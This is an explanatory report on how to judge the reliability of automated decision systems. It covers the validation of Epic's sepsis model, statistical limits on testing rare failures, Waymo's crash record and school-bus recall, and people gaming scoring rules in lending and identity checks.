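Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score exceeds a threshold set by the hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the study.

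Patel and colleagues' pooled figure of 0.65 comes from three studies with eleven sites and more than 900,000 patients. The evidence covers few organizations, since nine of the sites belong to one hospital network and the other two results both come from the University of Michigan.

The same model's performance also varied among the nine hospitals in the network, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUC was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of patients) and highest at two where 4% to 5% had it. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. The AUC would also tend to fall because, as in the two-hospital example above, patients who are all at high risk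 are hard to rank.

Epic's figures differ from the outside ones partly because the two sides counted sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. He considered the billing codes Epic had relied on too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

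*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outside study by Cull and colleagues, which also used diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. So Epic's figure may well have been reproducible under Epic's definition. But a hospital buys an alarm for a warning before sepsis develops, and a diagnosis code entered for billing doesn't show whether the warning came in time.

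Timing was a serious weakness of version 1. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before treatment started. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Much of the alarm's predictive ability had apparently come from the treatment decisions of the doctors it was supposed to alert.

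### Version 2 of the model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum of the inputs, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 stays at four health systems, starting when each system switched it on. A "stay" here includes an emergency visit that ends without admission.

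The table gives results at the threshold that would have caught 60% of septic patients at each site. Rows marked "per stay" count each stay once, while those marked "per prediction" count every score, judged by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
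| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC per prediction | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PPV per prediction | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

This time the model performed about as well as its developer had reported, or better. Epic had reported a per-stay AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Version 2 scored just below that range at Michigan, within it at Oregon and above it at the other two. Dutta and colleagues, who give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88, measured 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US.

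Version 2 also beat version 1 at all four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, but the choice of hospital affected performance about as much as the choice of version. Version 1's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at the most favourable site it did slightly better than Epic had claimed.

Local tuning is one likely reason that version 2 held up. Tuning a model on a hospital's own patients and then testing it on later ones removes much of the change of site and leaves mostly a change of date. All four systems had tuned the model, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning. A study at Tufts Medicine, described in the next part, used an untuned version and found a per-stay AUC of 0.86. That result comes from only one region, but it suggests that tuning isn't the whole explanation.

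Hospitals with similar AUCs can need different alarm thresholds. The threshold that would have caught 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer septic patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Wong and colleagues found each threshold from that site's own outcomes, which a hospital doesn't have when it installs the alarm.

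MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest PPV. One in five of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with about one in four at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The 60% figure leaves out some of the patients who most needed help. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of septic patients at Michigan and about 10% at Emory. If we count the excluded patients as misses, the model caught about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. These are fairer estimates for a hospital that wants to know what share of its septic patients the alarm will flag in time.

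Doctors' reactions to the alerts may also have raised the scores. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch and the hospitals had already been using version 1 alerts.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the model without showing its scores to staff. In their study of 198,494 stays, the AUC varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 research definition that the model had been trained on, and 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance. The patients and the scores were the same in all three cases. The difference of 0.09 is almost as large as that between the best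 and worst of the four health systems.

The mix of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the stays at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The overall AUC of 0.89 also reflects how well the model ranked very ill people above people well enough to go home, which a nurse could usually do without software.

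### One stay or many predictions

The sepsis alarm scores a patient dozens or hundreds of times, so researchers have to decide what counts as one test case. They normally use the whole hospital stay, according to *Transforming sepsis management*. This tends to give a higher AUC than treating each prediction as its own case.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 31,951 stays at three Tufts hospitals in the Boston area. For the per-stay analysis, they took one score from each stay, which was the highest from the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient did not develop sepsis, the highest from the entire stay.

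A patient's score might stay above the threshold for three hours on Monday, drop, and then rise again on Thursday, two hours before sepsis begins. With a score every 15 minutes, she has 12 high scores on Monday and 8 on Thursday. The per-stay analysis counts her as one success, and Monday's scores don't affect the result. If we instead judge each high score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, she has 8 correct warnings and 12 false ones.

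A patient who never develops sepsis can also have many high scores, but the per-stay method counts them as a single false alarm. Many patients without sepsis don't stay long enough to have a false alarm. At Tufts, half of them left within about five hours, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was nearly seven days. Patients without sepsis who stayed a long time were more likely to count as false alarms, because the method uses the highest score from the whole stay, but there were fewer of these patients.

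The per-stay method also uses information that nobody on the ward has. To pick out the eight hours before sepsis begins, the analyst has to know when it began. A nurse looking at a high score doesn't know whether it falls within those eight hours.

For the per-prediction analysis, Tuttle and colleagues checked each patient once an hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

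| Tufts, untuned version 2 | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Part of the fall in PPV is again due to a lower base rate, because sepsis is much less likely to begin in the next eight hours than at some point in a stay. The discarded false alarms and short stays explain part of the fall in AUC, which the base rate does not explain.

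The AUC fell by 0.24 at Tufts, but by only 0.03 to 0.07 at the four health systems in the table above and from 0.89 to 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. One difference is that Tufts used the untuned model. Another is probably that Tuttle and colleagues took a weighted average of separate AUCs for each hour after admission, so giving higher scores in the first hours of a stay, when most sepsis begins, did not raise the model's average AUC. Counting by stay does seem to overstate the model's performance, but 0.62 may understate it.

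They also simulated muting, in which each alert silences further alerts about the same patient for eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Suppose the alarm goes off at noon and sepsis begins at 9 p.m. The noon alert counts as false because it came more than eight hours before sepsis began, and it silences the alarm until 8 p.m., leaving only an hour for a useful warning. This was a harsh version of muting because it applied to every alert, while staff on a real ward often mute only the alerts they think are false.

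The time researchers allow between alert and sepsis matters for the same reason. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 of the model in two Houston emergency departments, where the model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. When sepsis at any time during the stay counted, sensitivity was 41.5% and PPV was 31.4%. When only sepsis in the six hours after the alert counted, sensitivity fell to 14.7% and PPV to 7.6%.

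The alerts were identical, but for half of the septic patients with an alert, it came after sepsis had begun. Even the 14.7% overstates performance, because the calculation no longer counts patients as septic if their sepsis fell outside the six hours. Only 550 of all 5,433 septic patients, about 10%, had an alert in the six hours before sepsis.

The right figure for a hospital depends on what it does with a high score. If staff use the score to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, it matters little whether sepsis begins in three hours or three days. Wong and colleagues found 4 to 8 high scores for each correct one over the whole stay. If every high score interrupts a nurse who is supposed to act now, the four-hour figure of 24 to 69 high scores for each correct one is more relevant. Silencing repeat alerts would lead to far fewer interruptions, but Wong and colleagues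 found that most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

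## Rare cases and how many trials it takes to bound them

A large hospital treats hundreds of septic patients a year, so it can count how many its sepsis alarm misses. Counting works less well when failures are rare. An average American driver would have to drive something like a hundred million miles before a death became likely, so a test drive without a death provides very little evidence that a driverless car is safer. A simple formula gives the highest failure rate consistent with a test that had no failures.

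### What a run without errors proves

If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n, unless n is small. A system with a failure rate above the limit would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

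| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per 100,000 decisions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

Even a long demo of ten flawless runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in four, though the true rate may be far lower.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one needs about 470 trials rather than 300 to get the limit down to 1%. If the tester then fixes the fault, the repaired software is a different system, and the earlier trials count towards it only if the repair broke nothing else.

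The formula also assumes the trials are representative. If a presenter runs 300 clean trials but leaves out a kind of hard case that makes up 5% of real use, the system could fail on every such case, and its overall failure rate could be as high as about 6% instead of 1%. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of these cases, and if the system handled all 15 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for them would still be 18%.

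The need for independent trials is easier to overlook. If a tester runs 100 scenes 30 times each, and the software always reacts to a scene in the same way, the 3,000 trials count as only 100 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3% rather than 0.1%.

Failures in real use cluster too. Five Waymo robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones around Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay area on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones, so seven safe passes are weaker evidence of reliability than seven independent trials would be.

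### Failure rates too low to test

The rule of three is practical for many high-stakes systems. A benefits agency that wants to show it wrongly refuses fewer than one applicant in 1,000 can check 3,000 random decisions. But for failures that could bring down an airliner, the usual target is about one per billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no feasible amount of testing can confirm a rate that low.

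By the rule of three, the test would need 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one copy of the software about 340,000 years, or 10,000 copies in parallel about 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

Butler and Finelli also considered trying to avoid so much testing by having separate teams write several versions of the software and having the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, so the versions may fail together far more often than that. Confirming that they don't would take as much testing as before.

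Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which the tester starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. If the tester initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

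t / (t + s).

Ten years without a failure give only an even chance of ten more. For a 95% chance of ten more, the tester would need to have seen 190 years without a failure.

### What evidence about the design adds

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, which may include mathematical proofs about parts of the software, an independent review, or a long record with a similar product. The Bayesian reply to the argument against testing is that this evidence reduces the number of trials needed.

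Littlewood, Strigini and others later worked on a cautious version of this reply, called conservative Bayesian inference. It uses only what the engineers are prepared to defend and assumes the worst about everything else. For example, engineers might be 90% sure, before any testing, that a system fails at most once in 10,000 cases, while the buyer needs 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. In the worst case, the system fails exactly once in 10,000 cases if the engineers are right, and just over once in 1,000 if they are wrong. The prior odds that they are right are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each trial without a failure raises the odds slightly, and it takes about 830 such trials to reach 19 to 1, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

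The reduction in trials depends on whether the 90% is justified. If it should have been 50%, the same 830 trials would support only 68% confidence, and the buyer would need almost 3,300. The engineers must also base their belief on evidence other than the test itself, or they count the same evidence twice. The design evidence has to cover the version the buyer will get and the conditions in which they will use it. Such evidence is probably harder to get for software that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody can review a neural network line by line like ordinary code.

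Prior evidence reduces the testing needed, but it does not help much with the aviation target. Engineers who started with 90% confidence that failures occur at most once in 10 billion hours would still need 830 million failure-free hours to support a claim of one failure per billion hours. At the lowest failure rates, nearly all the confidence has to come from the design.

### How safe driverless cars are, by severity of crash

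*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because a precise estimate requires enough fatal crashes to average out chance.

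Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same zero-event test for injuries takes only about 3.9 million miles. How much a driving record can prove therefore depends heavily on crash severity.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

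| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

For injuries of any kind, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses legally required crash reports, publishes the data, and has had its method peer reviewed.

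The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three crashes. Three could plausibly occur by chance if the true average were anywhere from less than one to nearly nine, so the data fit any reduction from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a big improvement on human drivers.

The evidence is weaker for single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. But human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and by the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, zero serious crashes in 67 million miles does establish an improvement, since the upper bound is 0.045 per million miles and the human rate is 0.15.

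The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, and a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind. For head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, the figures were 9 and 13, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

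Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. The company says it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Its mileage has almost reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's test, but that test requires zero deaths. At the national rate they used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have one death or none about 21% of the time. One death can therefore decide the result, and some deaths are hard to classify. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

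Waymo's low number of serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths as well. This assumes that the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is about the same in Waymo's crashes as in other crashes, but a rare software fault at high speed could make it higher.

The record includes little high-speed driving. The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to analyze. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars stick to roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and none of the cities gets much snow. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones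 in May. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company said that nobody had been hurt and that it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo's good record on city streets is consistent with this. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. But the human drivers Waymo is compared with include drunk and distracted ones, so the record shows that its cars do better than the average driver. It doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver, and nobody has good mileage data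 for such drivers.

### The school-bus fault

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out, which is illegal because children may be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, explains the cause. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car correctly waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on.

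Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions.

None of these incidents appears in the crash statistics, because there were no collisions. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure may well have been correct, but it didn't measure how the cars behaved around school buses.

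A test on buses alone might also have missed the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Peña later said the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000 a week, the cars had roughly 18,000 encounters between mid-September and mid-November, and the 12 citations come to one per 1,500 encounters. At that rate, a test of 300 random encounters would have had an 82% chance of finding no violations. The true violation rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

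In December, Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 since the start of the school year. Audacy reported another on 25 March.

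At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January a car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. So human drivers do this too, but a bad driver doesn't change how others drive, whereas a software release can put the same fault into thousands of cars within weeks.

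In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. At the assumed 2,000 encounters a week, 20 school weeks would include about 40,000 encounters, and the rule of three would put the citation rate below one in 13,000. This would be a real improvement if police and school districts were watching as closely as before.

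The episode also shows a problem with pooling miles from different software versions, as Waymo does in its crash comparison. Pooling makes estimates more precise, and Waymo points out that researchers have long grouped versions to study systems such as automatic braking. But most of the miles Waymo had accumulated by mid-September came from software without the fault, so they provided little evidence about the new release.

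### The chance of meeting something new

Testers can look for a fault around school buses only if someone thought to include school buses in the tests. Waymo's other recalls also involved uncommon situations. One covered cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road (NHTSA, 2026). Another followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

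There is a way to estimate how often a system will meet a type of case that nobody has recorded yet. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ N₁ / n,

where n is the number of cases so far and N₁ is the number of types that have come up exactly once.

For example, a test team might log 50 unusual events on the road:

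| Type of event | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Roadworks | 18 |
| Double-parked vehicle | 14 |
| Emergency vehicle | 7 |
| Animal on the road | 4 |
| Flooded lane | 2 |
| Funeral procession, fallen tree, loose mattress, parade float, officer directing traffic | 1 each |

Five of the 50 unusual events in the log are the only ones of their type, so the chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is about 5/50, or 10%. This is because an event removed from the log at random has a 5 in 50 chance of matching none of the remaining events, and the next event has about the same chance of matching none of those already logged.

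How often a fleet meets a new type of unusual event depends on how many miles it drives. If an unusual event occurs every 1,000 miles and ten per cent of them are of a new type, a new type turns up about every 10,000 miles at first. A fleet that covers 2 million miles a week would meet one roughly every 50 minutes. The rate falls as the log grows, but it can fall slowly if there are many types and each is very rare.

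The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, so a log from Phoenix is of little use for predicting events in snow. It also depends on how finely the team divides the types, because listing "officer directing traffic" and "officer directing traffic, then hidden by a truck" separately produces more singletons. Finally, it measures the chance of meeting a new type of event, not the chance of failure. A car may handle its first mattress well by treating it like any other obstacle.

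### Reaching rare cases sooner

Testers can simulate rare cases, work through a catalogue of them, or sample them more often than they occur in real life, instead of waiting for them to turn up. Each method greatly reduces the amount of driving needed but adds an assumption.

In a simulation, the driving software responds to an artificial road scene, which may be an altered recording of a real drive. The tester can stage a thousand near-collisions overnight without endangering anybody. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

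Relying on simulation adds the assumption that the simulated world behaves like the real one, including what the sensors pick up and how other people react. The choice of crashes also matters. Humans caused the Chandler crashes, often presumably by speeding, drinking or looking away, which are mistakes a computer easily avoids. Simulating those crashes can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes, such as waiting for a school bus and then driving on to get out of its way.

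A simulated comparison with a human driver can also leave out earlier decisions, such as how fast to approach. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that in its model an attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. The model may be right about the braking, but because it starts both drivers in the same situation, it can't account for the fact that a human who saw children and a crossing guard nearby might already have been going slower. The regulator is investigating how the cars are meant to behave in school zones, including their speed.

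Scenario catalogues cover rare cases more systematically. The tester lists types of situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and runs each many times at different speeds and distances. The tester then weights each type's failure rate by how often that type occurs, as in the case-mix formula, to get an overall failure rate.

This assumes that the catalogue is complete and the frequencies are right. Even a small gap in the catalogue can matter a great deal. If the catalogue covers 98% of unusual events, and the system fails on 0.1% of those but on 20% of the rest, about 80% of all its failures come from the 2% that nobody listed. The Good-Turing estimate can be used to roughly estimate the size of the gap, but not how badly the system performs there.

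Importance sampling, the third method, oversamples dangerous cases and then weights the results back, as evaluators can do with hard cases in a test set. If case x has real probability p(x) and the tester draws it with probability q(x), the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × the sum, over all failures, of p(x)/q(x).

Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in one drive out of 10,000, the car fails 5% of the time when this happens, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 5 per million drives. A tester could simulate 1,000 drives and have a pedestrian run out in half of them. About 25 of those 500 would end in failure, and each failure would get a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 25 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is 5 per million, with a standard error of about 20%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 5 million drives to be as precise.

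The 5,000-fold reduction in drives depends on knowing that pedestrians run out in one drive out of 10,000, a figure the tester has to get from another source. If they really run out in one drive out of 2,000, the estimate is five times too low, and more simulated drives will narrow its margin of error without correcting it. The tester also has to guess correctly where the dangers are. If a second kind of failure happens in drives without a pedestrian, only the 500 ordinary drives in the simulation can reveal it. Even if none of them fails, by the rule of three the failure rate on such drives could be as high as 0.6%, more than a thousand times the rate the tester just estimated.

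## Adversarial cases and systems that recognise a test

A driverless car meets some rare hazards by chance, such as a mattress falling off a truck. In lending, insurance and welfare, though, some people gain when the system gets their case wrong, so they have a reason to look for its failures. A good average over ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the system will perform once they do.

### Searching for a failure

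If each try at fooling a system has a 1% chance of working, and the tries are independent, someone who makes 200 of them succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

The formula for the demo with retakes also applies to an opponent who makes repeated attempts. Even if only one try in 1,000 works, an opponent who makes 200 tries has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. An opponent who finds an input that works can also reuse it or pass it on, and the system may then fail almost every time that input is used.

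A bank that locks an account after five failed attempts cuts the chance of a break-in to about 5% per account, but a criminal with 40 stolen identities still gets 200 tries. The formula may also understate the danger, because a person who learns from each refusal does better than one who guesses at random.

"Accuracy" can mean several things. Average-case accuracy is the share of correct decisions on an ordinary mix of cases. Worst-case accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right under every change in a defined set, such as any change of up to $500 in the stated income. Accuracy against an adaptive opponent is the share of cases the system still gets right after an opponent who knows the defence has searched for a way past it.

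Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a fraudster could submit any false claim in 100 versions, and the insurer's software catches 99 versions of each claim. Its average-case accuracy on false claims is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because one version of every claim gets through. A fraudster who tries the versions in random order needs about 50 tries on average, while one who has worked out what the software looks for may need only one or two. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy a fraudster can force using those 100 versions, but a real fraudster might think of others.

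### Applicants who respond to the rule

Many people who adjust to a decision rule break no law. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game. A decision maker publishes a rule, and each applicant sees it and may spend effort or money to change their data. Applicants who would otherwise fail make the least burdensome change that gets them accepted, as long as acceptance is worth more to them than the burden. The decision maker wants to give each applicant the decision that their original data warranted.

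For example, suppose 1,000 loan applicants have savings spread evenly between $0 and $4,000, and those with at least $2,000 will repay while the rest will not. On past data, a rule that approves everyone with at least $2,000 is 100% accurate. But if a loan is worth $300 to an applicant, and making savings look larger costs 30 cents per dollar, applicants with between $1,000 and $2,000 gain by inflating their savings to the threshold. If they all do so, the lender approves 750 people instead of 500, and the rule's accuracy falls to 75%.

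A lender who expects this can raise the threshold to $3,000. Applicants with more than $2,000 will top up their savings to reach it, those with less won't, and accuracy returns to 100%. Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision maker can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do here. For costs in general, they show that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to the easier goal of finding a rule that is better than its close neighbours.

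The higher threshold makes 250 creditworthy people spend up to $300 each to look richer, and it works only if they all do so. If half of all applicants ignore the incentive, the lender refuses 125 people who would have repaid. With the original threshold, it would have made 125 bad loans instead. Accuracy is 87.5% either way, but the errors hurt creditworthy applicants in the first case and the lender in the second. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) warns that rules which are optimal in the standard model can impose severe burdens when people don't behave as the model assumes.

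Lenders often keep their rules secret for this reason. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the effect of disclosing a scoring rule in Kenya, where some lenders score borrowers by how they use their phones. They gave 1,557 people an app that mimicked such a product and paid them if, for example, it guessed that they had a high income. Disclosing the rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average, but by only about 8% for a model that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake. Outgoing texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than its variability.

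People responded less neatly than in the loan example. *Alternative Microfoundations* notes that those who saw the rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who had only a vague idea of the rule often got the direction wrong. Participants also earned money specifically for fooling the app, and no real loans were at stake, so a real lender's loss could be larger or smaller than 23%.

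This is concept shift, as described in the sepsis section, but caused by the rule itself. Savings of $2,000 indicated a good borrower until the lender started rewarding savings. A validation study on past records can't detect the problem, because the people in those records had no reason to respond to a rule that didn't exist yet.

### Gaming and real improvement

Some responses to a rule are desirable. An applicant who pays off a credit card may improve both their score and their chance of repaying a loan, while one who borrows from a cousin for a week to look richer changes only the data. Both count as gaming in Hardt and colleagues' model, because the correct decision there depends on each person's original data.

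After making loans, a lender can partly distinguish genuine rises in applicants' savings from cosmetic ones. If people whose savings rose just before they applied default more often than long-standing savers with the same score, some of the rise was probably cosmetic.

It isn't always possible to separate them, as American health insurance shows. The government pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members, using a risk score based on recorded diagnoses, so a plan earns more by recording more diagnoses. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that this makes the plans' 2026 risk scores about 10% higher than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. After an adjustment required by law, the scores are still about 4% too high, which costs $22 billion.

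Some of the difference comes from fraud and some from plans that keep fuller records, and MedPAC says the available data often can't separate the causes. The size of the effect is also disputed. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an estimate of only 1.5% to 2% from an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare. Changing the formula seems to have reduced the gap. MedPAC estimates that the gap before adjustment was 14% in 2024, and attributes most of the decline to a revised formula that is less sensitive to differences in recording.

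### Face-spoofing tests

Software that checks identity remotely has to detect spoofs, such as a mask or a photo in place of a live face. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms for NIST on about 20,000 spoofing attempts of nine types. When each algorithm was set to reject 1% of genuine users, four caught every attempt to impersonate someone with a photo. On another type of spoof, which NIST didn't name, even the best algorithm missed 13%. Every algorithm had a higher error rate when the same photos were framed more closely, which suggests that some had relied on the photo's surroundings.

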